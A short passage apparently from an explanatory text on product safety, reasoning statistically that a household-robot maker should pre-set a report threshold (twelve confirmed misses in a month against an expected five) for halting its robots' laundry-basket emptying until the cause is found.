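The maker should also decide in advance how many reports will make it act. Suppose its tests imply about five misses a month across all homes. If that estimate is right, 12 or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 180 months. Twelve confirmed reports in a month should therefore be enough for the maker to stop all its robots from emptying laundry baskets until it finds the cause.
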